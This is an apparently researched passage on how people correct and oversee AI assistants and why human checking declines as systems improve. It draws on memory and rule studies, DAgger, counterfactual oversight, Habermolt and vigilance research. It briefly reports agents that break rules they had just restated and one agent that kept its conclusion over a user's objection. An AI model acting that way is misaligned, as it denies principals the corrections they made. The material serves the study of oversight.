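Once Ruth has explained about the swimming lessons, the assistant can store her correction in three places. The first is a written rule, a line in the instructions the assistant reads before each task, such as "no meetings after five on Thursdays in term time". The second is a memory, a note in a larger store from which the system retrieves whatever seems relevant to the task. The third is the model's weights, which change when the model is trained on examples of what Ruth wants.

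| | Written rules | Stored memory | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes | Seconds, often automatically | Usually days or longer, in batches |
| Reach | Every action in the rule's scope, if the model follows it | Only actions for which the system retrieves the note | Potentially every action, including ones nobody had in mind |
| Reversibility | Delete the line | Delete the note, if the principal can find it | Restore an earlier copy and lose later improvements |
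| Risk to other behaviour | Rules that are too broad or that conflict | Notes that are stale, planted or used in the wrong place | Damage to unrelated skills and to behaviour that has passed safety tests |

Memory is the easiest place to store corrections and the least dependable. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether four memory systems helped agents learn how their users like to be assisted. Systems that retrieved notes by similarity did no better than an agent with no memory. A system that kept its notes in files did better and adapted when preferences changed, but it also applied preferences in situations where they didn't belong. Even when given the right preference, agents often kept to the model's default way of interacting. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) traces one simulated user whose tastes in food changed over 20 tasks. Retrieval by similarity returned outdated records and missed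 lasting preferences that didn't resemble the current request, while a memory that a language model regularly rewrote as a summary did better. The failures occurred mainly because the system did not retrieve notes it had stored.

Written rules avoid the retrieval problem, since the model sees all of them every time, but it may still not follow them. Zhou and colleagues took 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent had gone against a correction. From these they made 19 new tasks with 29 preferences to check, and ran six models on them. With no reminder, the models followed 31.6% of the preferences. A memory system called Mem0 raised this to 42.5%, and showing the model all the rules raised it to 55.0%. Showing only the relevant rules gave about the same result (54.0%). The agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke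 it.

Compliance rose to 70.1% when the system checked the result. In that version, each rule specifies when it applies and what counts as breaking it. A small program checks the simple rules, and a language model checks those that need interpretation. If the work breaks a rule, the system can block the action or send the work back for revision. This works well for Ruth's rule about Thursdays, because a program can read a calendar, but not for "Be warmer to my sister."

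In a larger test, simulated users corrected the agents during some tasks, and the researchers then measured the agents on new tasks without further corrections. On one benchmark, with the checked rules, GPT-5.6 Luna broke a preference in 34.7% of its responses, compared with 73.6% with the best competing method, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still broke one in 68.8%. On travel planning, the rates for all three models tested were between 12.6% and 14.5%. The method therefore helps a lot, but many corrections still have no effect. The agents' task performance hardly changed. The evidence is narrow because the first experiment used one person's preferences and the second used simulated users.

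Training the weights can teach a model habits that nobody can put into words. Misra and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on simulated records of this kind, 10,000 for emails and 20,000 for summaries. They measured how much editing its drafts needed, relative to their length. Some simulated users fixed everything they disliked in a draft, while others fixed only some of what they disliked.

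Which of the two training methods worked better for summaries depended on how thoroughly the user edited. Training directly on the edited summaries cut the editing from 0.95 to 0.54 with thorough editors. With partial editors it achieved almost nothing (0.93), because the model learned to produce half-corrected text. The second method, which assumes only that the edited version is better than the draft, worked better with partial editors (0.83), but with thorough editors it made the summaries worse than no training did (1.08). The models it produced also tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, so the researchers had to trim their output. For emails, the second method worked well with both kinds of editor, cutting the editing from about 0.5 to 0.34. Combining the two methods worked best for summaries, reducing the editing to 0.21 for thorough editors and 0.36 for partial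 ones.

Few principals could supply that much data. At 200 messages a week, 10,000 messages take almost a year, and a principal who catches eight errors a week would have corrected only about 400 of them. Companies solve this by pooling many users' corrections, as Tencent did. Dong and colleagues report that their model also improved for users outside the company and kept improving as the data grew. With pooling, each correction affects many more people, so one person's habit of writing curt emails can influence a stranger's assistant.

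Gao and colleagues decided against training the model's weights for each user because it would be expensive with millions of users, could make the model worse at other tasks, and could invalidate the results of the developer's pre-release safety tests. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) raise a related worry about AI systems that vote on an investor's behalf. A model trained only on an investor's votes about environmental and social questions may predict their other votes less well.

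For most corrections, a written rule with an automatic check is the best place to start. Memory suits facts that matter occasionally, such as a client's allergy. Retraining the model's weights is the last resort for a single principal, and makes sense mainly when a company has thousands of similar corrections and the means to test the result.

### Testing a change and undoing it

Before a new rule takes effect, the assistant should rerun some old cases with it. These should include messages the principal corrected and messages they read carefully and approved. With the new rule, Ruth's assistant should turn down the client's Thursday invitation and still accept one for Wednesday. If it also turns down her mother's birthday dinner, which falls on a Thursday, the rule is too broad. If the principal changes their mind, they have to remove or relabel the old cases this affects, or the assistant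 will fail the test for doing what they now want.

Zhou and colleagues automate part of this. For each rule that gets an automatic check, their system writes examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate run of a language model then labels the examples without seeing the intended answers and judges whether the check preserves the rule's meaning. The check goes live only if the labels match the intended answers and it gives the right result on every example. The system has up to three rounds of revision to meet these conditions. These tests only compare the check with the rule, so if the system misunderstood Ruth in the first place, the check will enforce that misunderstanding.

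Retrained weights need a much wider test, because retraining can cause damage in tasks very different from the one corrected. A test of only meeting requests would not reveal that the assistant has started to repeat itself in condolence letters.

After the tests, it's sensible to hold the affected messages in the outbox for the first week. If a correction to the rules or memory turns out to be bad, dated copies of both are enough to restore the earlier version of the assistant. If the correction changed the weights, the developer can go back to an earlier copy, but this also loses every good correction made since then, so it's important to keep the corrections themselves and retrain without the bad ones. The principal should also keep a log of which rules and memories went into each message, so that if one turns out to be wrong, they can find the other messages it may have spoiled.

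### Why copying past behaviour fails

An assistant still needs correcting even if it can learn from ten years of the principal's sent mail. Training it to imitate what the principal did is known as behavioural cloning. The well-known flaw of this method is that the assistant gets into situations the principal never faced, which the archive doesn't cover.

Suppose the assistant confuses two clients and offers Hargreaves 15% off. Hargreaves asks for the discount on next year's order too. The principal never offered a discount by mistake, so the archive has no example of how to withdraw one. The assistant is now in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another mistake, and that mistake will lead to a situation that is even less familiar.

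*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on how much worse a system can do than the person it imitates. Suppose a task has T steps, and the system departs from the person's choice at an average rate of ε in situations the person would have reached. If each step carries a penalty of at most 1, the system's expected total penalty exceeds the person's by at most T²ε. For 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 400 × 0.01 = 4.

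The square arises because one error can ruin every step after it. Suppose the chance of an error averages 1% over 20 steps. If all of that risk falls on the first step, the chance of an error there is 20%, and if that error ruins all 20 steps, the expected number of ruined steps is 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the chance is instead 1% at every step, and an error still ruins everything from that point on, the expected number is about 2. If errors don't spread, it is Tε, or 0.2.

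Ross and colleagues' solution is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train the system on the person's own behaviour.
2. Let the system act, and record every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the person what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train the system again on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the version that does best in testing.

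*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) has the person answer the question "Do I agree with the learner's action?" and, if not, say what the learner should have done. In the early rounds the person can also make some of the decisions, because a badly trained system gets into situations that a better one would never reach.

With enough rounds, DAgger produces a system whose expected cost exceeds the person's by at most uTε plus a constant, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate, and u is the most that a single wrong step can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost is the number of steps on which the system and the person disagree, u is at most 1 and the main term is Tε. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, that term is 0.2 instead of 4.

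The comparison makes DAgger look somewhat better than it is. The ε in its bound is the error rate that the best available system could achieve across all the situations visited during training, including the awkward ones, so it may well be higher than 1%. The constant also matters in a short task, where it could easily be larger than 0.2. And the proof requires the training objective to have a mathematical property, strong convexity, that large neural networks generally lack. Ross and colleagues did show that the method works in practice, where it beat earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

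Two further assumptions are harder to meet for a stand-in. The first is that mistakes are recoverable. If one bad step can ruin the whole task whatever the person does next, u can be as large as T, and the bound is back to T²ε. Leaking a diagnosis, unlike getting a meeting time wrong, can't be undone. The second is that the person will say what to do in every situation the system reaches, over a number of rounds roughly proportional to the length of the task. A principal who bought an assistant to save time won't put up with this, though a racing driver may for an afternoon.

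Still, a principal who corrects the assistant's drafts is already providing this kind of data, because each draft responds to a situation the assistant helped to create. When the principal edits the fourth email to Hargreaves, the assistant gets the example that the archive lacked. However, an edited draft may differ from what the principal would have written, because people leave in sentences they would never have written themselves. Misra and colleagues' results for partial editors show what a model learns from such edits.

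### Asking about a small random share

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed asking the person about very few decisions, an idea known as counterfactual oversight. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* explains it. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, a project on it was recommended for $50,000 in funding.

Whenever the system needs a person's judgment, it predicts what the person would say if asked and acts on that prediction. In a small, random fraction of cases, it also shows the person the decision and its context and asks for feedback. It doesn't wait for the answer, which may come hours later. These answers are used to train the predictor, which supervises all the other decisions.

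Because the principal sees so few decisions, they can think carefully about each one. Their careful judgment is the standard for what counts as an error, so these answers are the right training data for the predictor. Training it on hurried approvals given between meetings would teach it to predict what the principal lets through when busy.

The coin does more than save time. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that ordinary training data goes out of date and may contain accidental patterns that don't hold in real use. If the system can't predict which decisions the person will examine, those decisions can't differ systematically from the rest, so a system that behaves well on them should behave well elsewhere. Opening the messages that look odd, as the principal prefers to do, gives no such guarantee.

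Christiano's illustrative chance of heads was 0.001%, for a setting in which one person might oversee thousands of machines. At that rate, a principal whose assistant sends 200 messages a week would see one message about every ten years. A more realistic 5% would mean seeing ten messages a week. At the same error and detection rates as before, the principal would make about 20 corrections a year, compared with more than 400 from reading every message. The sample is representative but small, so the predictor has to learn a lot from each answer.

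The proposal's biggest assumption is that the system can predict a person's judgments. Christiano argues that a system with a good general understanding of people needs few direct observations to do this. Someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can work out that the speaker would object to dropping them. He expected good enough predictors by the time AI reached roughly human level, and accepted that weaker ones would make mistakes that a human overseer would catch. Peng and colleagues' digital twins gained almost nothing from hundreds of answers about a person, which suggests that general understanding may not extend to one individual's quirks. The proposal also assumes that the system cooperates with oversight, as Christiano says every form of oversight does.

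Random sampling is poor at catching rare, serious errors. If one message in a thousand leaks a secret, the assistant leaks about ten a year, and a 5% sample contains one of them every two years on average. Even then, the principal sees it too late to stop it. The principal should therefore still approve delicate messages in advance and use the random sample for everything else. It's best to label the two sets of corrections separately, because training on both as if they were one random sample would make delicate messages seem more common than they are.

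### A platform where few people made corrections

All of these methods need people to make corrections, and Low and colleagues could observe whether people do so on their platform, Habermolt. There, an AI agent interviews its user and writes what it learns into a memory, a single free-text document. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open debates, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes a short opinion in the user's name. Agents can also propose joint statements. Every agent ranks the proposals, and the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares them in pairs, picks the winner.

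Users can edit anything at any time, including the memory, the opinions and the rankings, and the platform then recalculates the result. It also emails each user every week about one of their agent's recent actions. A language model picks the action that seems most likely to misrepresent the user, and the email links directly to the page for correcting it.

By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 debates and 2,404 opinions. Of the 91 users whose agent had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one, and 82% of the opinions had never changed. Agents may have changed some of the other 18% without the user's involvement, since their scheduled runs can update old opinions.

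There are reasons to doubt that the other 83 users were happy with what their agents wrote. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745 (where 1 means identical), compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more unusual views. But in one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", which 36 people are unlikely to have chosen independently. Longer memories didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

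The few users who complained mostly had subtle objections. Over 12 exchanges, they toned down claims that were too strong, such as by changing "essential" to "supporting", added considerations that the agent had left out, and asked for simpler language. One wrote, "I don't even know what this is saying." No recipient would notice these errors, because the opinions were fluent and roughly matched the users' views. In nine of the exchanges, the user saved a new version, and in two of those the user had also rewritten parts by hand. In one of the three that failed, the user objected that central planning had not worked in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

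In Low and Duys's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, the platform's founders say they designed revision as an afterthought and came to see it as the part that deserved the most care. They found that getting people to come back was at least as hard as representing them accurately. They think this is because nobody bothers to check an agent when the outcome changes nothing. Ruth has more at stake in her inbox than in an online debate, so she is probably more likely to correct her assistant than the platform's users, of whom one in eleven corrected theirs.

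When users did make corrections, most of these reached the agent's memory and affected what it wrote next, but not what it had already written. If an agent had expressed the same misunderstanding in ten other debates, the user had to find and fix each one, so more active agents took more work to correct. Low and colleagues recommend splitting the memory into separate entries and recording which entries shaped which contributions, so that a correction can be traced to the earlier contributions it affects. Users can still edit old opinions on Habermolt, but an assistant that has misunderstood its principal for three months may have put the mistake into dozens of sent emails, which the principal can only correct by writing to the recipients.

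## Why it pays people to check less as the system improves

Only one in eleven Habermolt users ever corrected their agent, which may reflect a sensible use of time rather than laziness. Checking takes time, and when a system makes few mistakes, or mistakes that do little harm, its user may do better to spend that time on something else. This holds even for an attentive user who knows exactly how often the system goes wrong.

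### What a check is worth

The chance that reading a message before it goes out catches an error is p·d, the error rate times the detection rate. If L is the loss the principal suffers from an error that gets through, one check saves p·d·L on average. If c is what the check costs, mostly in the principal's time, checking pays as long as p·d·L is greater than c, which means as long as

p > c/(d·L)

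Below that error rate, the principal is better off letting the messages go.

Suppose the principal with 200 messages a week needs half a minute to read each one and values their time at $120 an hour, so c is $1. They notice 80% of errors, and an error that gets through costs them $50. The threshold is then 1/(0.8 × 50), or 2.5%.

At an error rate of 5%, each check saves $2 on average and costs $1. The principal reads everything, which costs $200 a week, and loses another $100 to the two errors they miss, for a total of $300. When the error rate falls to 2%, each check saves only 80 cents on average, so the principal stops reading and all four errors get through. Twice as many errors are delivered, but the principal's weekly cost falls from $300 to $200. The error rate would have to fall to 1% before the unread messages contained only two errors, as many as the principal missed when reading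 everything.

If an error costs the principal only $1, the threshold is 125%, and no assistant is bad enough to be worth checking.

The formula leaves out the cost of fixing an error. If rewriting a message takes $5 of the principal's time, catching an error saves only $45, and the threshold rises slightly to 2.8%. The formula also leaves out what the assistant learns from corrections. If each correction prevents one further error on average, a check is worth twice as much and the threshold falls to 1.25%.

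The formula also makes checking all or nothing. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) instead lets a worker choose how hard to check. The workers in its basic model have no biases and know how accurate the AI is. One of its curves for the share of errors caught is d = 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the worker's effort and α is their skill at checking. With this curve, each extra unit of effort catches the same fraction of the remaining errors.

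If every minute of checking also costs the same, a sensible principal gradually checks less as the system improves. For example, a principal who loses $50 per error might spend 80 cents checking each message at an error rate of 5% and catch 80% of the errors. At 2%, they would spend 35 cents and catch half. At 1%, they would stop reading. Two errors a week get through in all three cases, so the better assistant saves time but doesn't reduce the number of delivered errors. This is less alarming than the doubling in the all-or-nothing case, but most people would still expect a better assistant to let fewer errors through.

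The cost of a check can also change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), a theoretical paper about an economy full of AI agents, sets it at w·t/S, where w is the checker's wage, t is the time it takes to find out whether the work was good, and S is the checker's experience. As AI takes over routine work, people get less practice, so S falls and checking becomes more expensive. A principal who hasn't written to a client for a year will probably need more than half a minute to tell whether a message to that client is right. If the cost of a check, c, doubles to $2, the threshold doubles to 5%, and the principal may stop checking an assistant that hasn't improved.

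### Errors that other people pay for

The $50 is only the principal's loss. A customer who plans around a wrong delivery date also loses something. Suppose each error costs other people $100, for a total of $150.

| Error rate | What the principal reads | Errors delivered a week | Cost to the principal | Cost to others | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Everything | 2 | $300 | $200 | $500 |
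| 2% | Everything | 0.8 | $240 | $80 | $320 |
| 2% | Nothing | 4 | $200 | $400 | $600 |

With the better assistant, the principal saves $40 a week by not reading, but this costs other people $320. The combined weekly cost to the principal and others rises from $320 to $600. It was $500 with the worse assistant, so the improvement has left people worse off overall, even though the principal has gained.

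A principal who had to pay the full $150 would have a threshold of 0.83% and would keep reading at 2%. At error rates between 0.83% and 2.5%, not reading is best for the principal but not for everyone as a whole. Some of the other people's losses eventually fall on the principal, since customers who keep getting wrong dates go elsewhere, and a far-sighted principal would already include this in the $50. But this happens only when people notice the mistakes.

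Catalini and colleagues expect the same thing to happen across the economy. They argue that it becomes "privately rational" for firms to deploy AI systems that nobody has checked, because the firms keep the gains while others share the risk. In their model, making firms liable makes them willing to spend more on checking. The paper has no data on the size of the effect, but the conflict doesn't depend on the details of the model. It arises whenever a principal pays for the checks but not for all of the errors.

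Huang and colleagues describe a similar conflict between workers and their employers. In their model, a more capable AI can leave the employer worse off, because workers who are bad at checking are tempted to hand over tasks they would have done better themselves. They illustrate the model with one clinician's diagnoses of 38 cases. The clinician alone got every finding right in 45% of cases, and the AI alone did so in 37%. With the AI's output, the clinician took about a third less time per case and got every finding right in 39%. The clinician's two scores differ by only two cases, so the example is hardly evidence for the model.

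### When it is safe to stop

People can safely stop checking when errors are small, affect only the principal, occur at a steady rate and are independent of one another. When a system misfiles a receipt, for example, the owner loses a few minutes at tax time, and the next receipt is no more likely to be misfiled. Much of an email assistant's work doesn't meet these conditions.

Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost the principal $20 each and the remaining one costs $30,000. The average is still about $50. But at four errors a week, the principal will wait nearly five years, on average, for the first expensive one. Until then, they will believe that errors cost $20. That puts the threshold at 6.25%, so they wouldn't have checked even the original assistant. It's therefore better to apply the formula to each kind of message separately. If an error in a contract would cost $2,000, reading contracts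 is worth it until fewer than one in 1,600 is wrong.

The error rate can also go back up, for example after a software update or when the assistant is given a new job. If it rises from 2% to 10%, a principal who reads nothing loses $1,000 a week, when reading everything would bring the cost down to $400. The decision to stop checking was correct when the principal made it, but they may not find out for a long time that it no longer is, because they aren't checking. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) models this problem with many users who can do a task themselves, accept the AI's answer or verify it. Users learn the truth about the AI only when they verify. When they accept an answer unchecked, they get a less reliable signal that is biased towards optimism. In one version, they also absorb the beliefs of the people they are connected to, so a popular enthusiast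 can spread untested confidence.

Clustered errors cause a different problem. An error rate of 2% might mean four wrong messages every week, or it might mean 49 perfect weeks followed by one in which all 200 messages are wrong, perhaps because the assistant used last year's price list. That week would cost the principal $10,000. Reading one message a day costs about $350 over the 50 weeks and would probably expose the problem within a day or two. The formula leads to the wrong decision here because it counts only the single error that a check catches. An automated reviewer may not help much with such clusters if it resembles the assistant. Catalini and colleagues warn that when AI checks AI, the two may share blind spots.

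Developers seem to understand what makes it safe to check an agent less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents and asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy. Most wanted reliability, but more than half of the answers also called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Limiting what an agent can do and making its actions reversible both reduce L, and actions that are easy to see take little effort to check.

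If people followed the formula, the freedom they gave an agent would depend a lot on what was at stake in the task. But Wu and colleagues found that this freedom varied much more between developers than between activities. Some of this variation could be reasonable, since developers differ in how well they check and what their time is worth. Yet 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Careful code review doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't.

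### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how oversight changes with experience among people who used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the program run without asking for any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

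The rise in automatic approval could mean that people stop looking after they have watched a program succeed several hundred times. Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users direct their attention better, watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong instead of focusing on routine approvals.

The rise in interruptions is weaker support for Anthropic's view than it looks. A user who approves every command can simply refuse a bad one, but a user who has turned approval requests off has to interrupt to stop it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users stepped in less often overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry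 on.

But the figures don't prove that people became less vigilant either. Claude Code requires approvals by default, so some people may have needed time to set it up the way they wanted. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. The data on approvals cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Those who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the results must have averaged about five a day, so they probably differ from beginners in more than experience.

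Anthropic also found that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of times people intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The threshold would explain this drop, but so would people checking as carefully as ever and finding less to fix. Anthropic doesn't report how many errors users missed, so we can't tell whether vigilance declined or shifted elsewhere.

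Another possibility is that experienced users check larger pieces of work at a time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic model of automation, describes runs of AI steps in which a person checks only the final output. This saves time, but every step has to succeed. If steps fail independently, a run of ten succeeds about 60% of the time when each step has a 5% chance of failure, and about 90% of the time when that chance is 1%. Longer runs therefore become worthwhile as the system improves.

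Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is consistent with this account. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each prompt set off around ten actions on average, with about five for people who seemed to be novices at the task and 12 for experts. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

A principal would find it harder to supervise an email assistant in this way, because people can't test an email before sending it as they can test code before releasing it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public programming interface were irreversible, and gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

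### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Usage data can't show whether a better system makes people try less, because users choose their own tasks and settings. An earlier experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, comes closer to showing this. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job. The recruiters had to judge candidates only on mathematical ability. Each application had a right answer, because the applications came from a survey that had tested people's mathematics.

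Recruiters received, at random, either no AI advice or advice that was right about 75% of the time, 85% of the time or always. They knew how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications without help, practised with the AI on eight more, and then judged the 32 that counted.

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, and they followed its advice less often. They also made slightly better judgments, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that took account of the recruiters' confidence, not on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the worse AI.

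The recruiters had little financial reason to check carefully. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, or about 63 cents for each of the 32 applications if it was spread evenly. A flawless check of one application added an average of about 9 cents to the bonus with the 85% accurate AI and 16 cents with the 75% accurate AI. Professional pride presumably gave them another reason to check.

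Dell'Acqua also has a formal model, in which a recruiter makes an effort only when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds the cost of the effort. This is the threshold c/(d·L) with d and L both equal to 1. Because the model assumes that effort always produces the right answer, people make perfect decisions with a useless AI, which they ignore, and with a perfect one, which they follow, but they do worse with anything in between.

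The experiment is decent evidence that better advice reduces effort, and weaker evidence that it reduces accuracy. The results don't justify buying a bad AI. Recruiters with either imperfect system did better, on average, than those with none, and recruiters with perfect advice did best.

### Less review of more code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar decline in effort among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Yu and colleagues think habit explains these changes better than justified trust does. They argue that people who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more code but inspect it just as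 closely.

The threshold implies that a reviewer who correctly learns that errors are rare has good reason to inspect less. Better code also leaves less to comment on, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of whether the code improved. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approvals much better than the date did, which suggests that a general improvement in the code isn't the whole explanation. But the same pattern would appear if reviewers were learning from experience how reliable the agent is.

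Reviewers may also check less for reasons other than trust in AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviewers in open-source AI projects were writing fewer comments per line on all kinds of changes, including those with no sign of AI involvement. Some changes without such signs probably still contained AI-written code, but reviewers may also have been short of time.

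*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose reviewers had more to do. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests (proposed code changes) a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had tripled, while the number of human reviewers had grown by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work.

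Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. This finding, from 802 developers and almost 200,000 pull requests, is the best evidence here that people can check much less without obvious harm. But the number of reverts still grew because developers made more pull requests overall. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold with AI use, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

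Reverts are also a poor measure of silent errors, because a developer undoes a change only after somebody has noticed a problem, and fewer people were reading the code. He and colleagues point out that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain, and they conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

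## How well people catch errors when they do check

The principal with 200 messages a week is assumed to notice 80% of the errors in the messages they read. So far this detection rate, d, has stayed the same however long the principal reads and however rarely the assistant makes mistakes. Real people are less consistent. It makes sense for them to check less as a system improves, but they also tend to notice a smaller share of the errors in the messages they still check.

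Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, has four explanations for why people miss errors. People tire during a long session, miss things that rarely appear, pay less attention to a machine that has worked well, and lose skills they no longer use. A better assistant makes all but the first of these problems worse, because its errors are rarer, its principal trusts it more, and the principal gets less practice.

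### Attention over a long session

In the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more and more submarines as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he devised a similarly monotonous test.

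Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a test in which a pointer moved around a blank white dial, one step every second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 steps, and the participant had to report each skip. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break fully restored it. A phone call encouraging people to try harder also helped, but telling them in advance when to expect more skips did not.

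At half a minute per message, a principal who reads all 200 in one sitting reaches Mackworth's half-hour mark at the sixtieth. But checking email is only loosely like watching his clock. A skipped step is over in a second, while a message stays on the screen until the principal deals with it. Messages are also more varied than the movements of a pointer, and experiments with more complicated displays have had mixed results. In one, people who watched three displays at once got worse almost immediately. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

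Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such experiments, separates a person's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well they can tell a signal from its background, and the criterion is how much evidence they want before they report one. A principal with poor sensitivity doesn't notice an odd price, while one with a strict criterion notices it but thinks it's probably fine. The National Academies conclude that in many studies only the criterion changed, perhaps because people had learnt how rare the signals were. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, also raises the possibility that people look away or daydream for a while, which produces much the same statistics.

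### Errors that hardly ever appear

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searched for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage, and each picture stayed up until they answered. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, as Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Wolfe and colleagues thought that people gave up searching sooner after a long run of pictures without a tool.

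Professionals also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists saw in that period showed cancer. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were found by all six radiologists in that session.

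Besides rarity, the two conditions differed in setting, since the second took place in a laboratory and the radiologists knew they were in a study. But the radiologists presumably cared more about patients they believed to be real, which should have made them more careful at work than in the laboratory. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes similar effects in people who read cervical cancer tests and in newly trained airport screeners.

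An error can also be rare within a fairly common category. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game who were looking for 78 illegal items. The players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and the players spotted them only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. At 200 messages a week, 0.15% is about one message every three weeks. A principal who is good at spotting wrong meeting times may therefore overlook the one message that reveals a diagnosis.

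Some of these misses are slips of the finger. Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar search task with 20 people, half of whom could press a key to take back their previous answer. People without that key missed 10% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 31% when 2% did. People with it missed 4% and 10%, a difference that could easily be chance. Many people had evidently seen the tool but pressed the key for "nothing there" out of habit. They were answering in under three seconds, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so slips probably don't explain the missed cancers. But they could explain many of the misses when someone clicks through approval requests.

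*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. The published results probably exaggerate this drop in willingness, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which often happens when weak results go unpublished.

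The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A principal checking emails gets no such feedback, so their criterion may shift less than a volunteer's. However, a silent error can be followed by a reply that makes the email seem correct, as when a customer who was mistakenly quoted last year's price writes back to say thanks.

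Rarity takes back part of what a better assistant offers. Suppose an assistant's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and its principal misses errors at the rates Fleck and Mitroff measured without the correction key. At 10%, there are 20 errors a week, and the principal misses 19% of them, or 3.8. At 2%, there are four errors, and the principal misses 31%, or 1.2. The assistant makes 80% fewer errors, but only about two-thirds fewer get through. (Tools in pictures are not wrong prices in emails, so the exact numbers won't carry over.)

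### Trust built by past success

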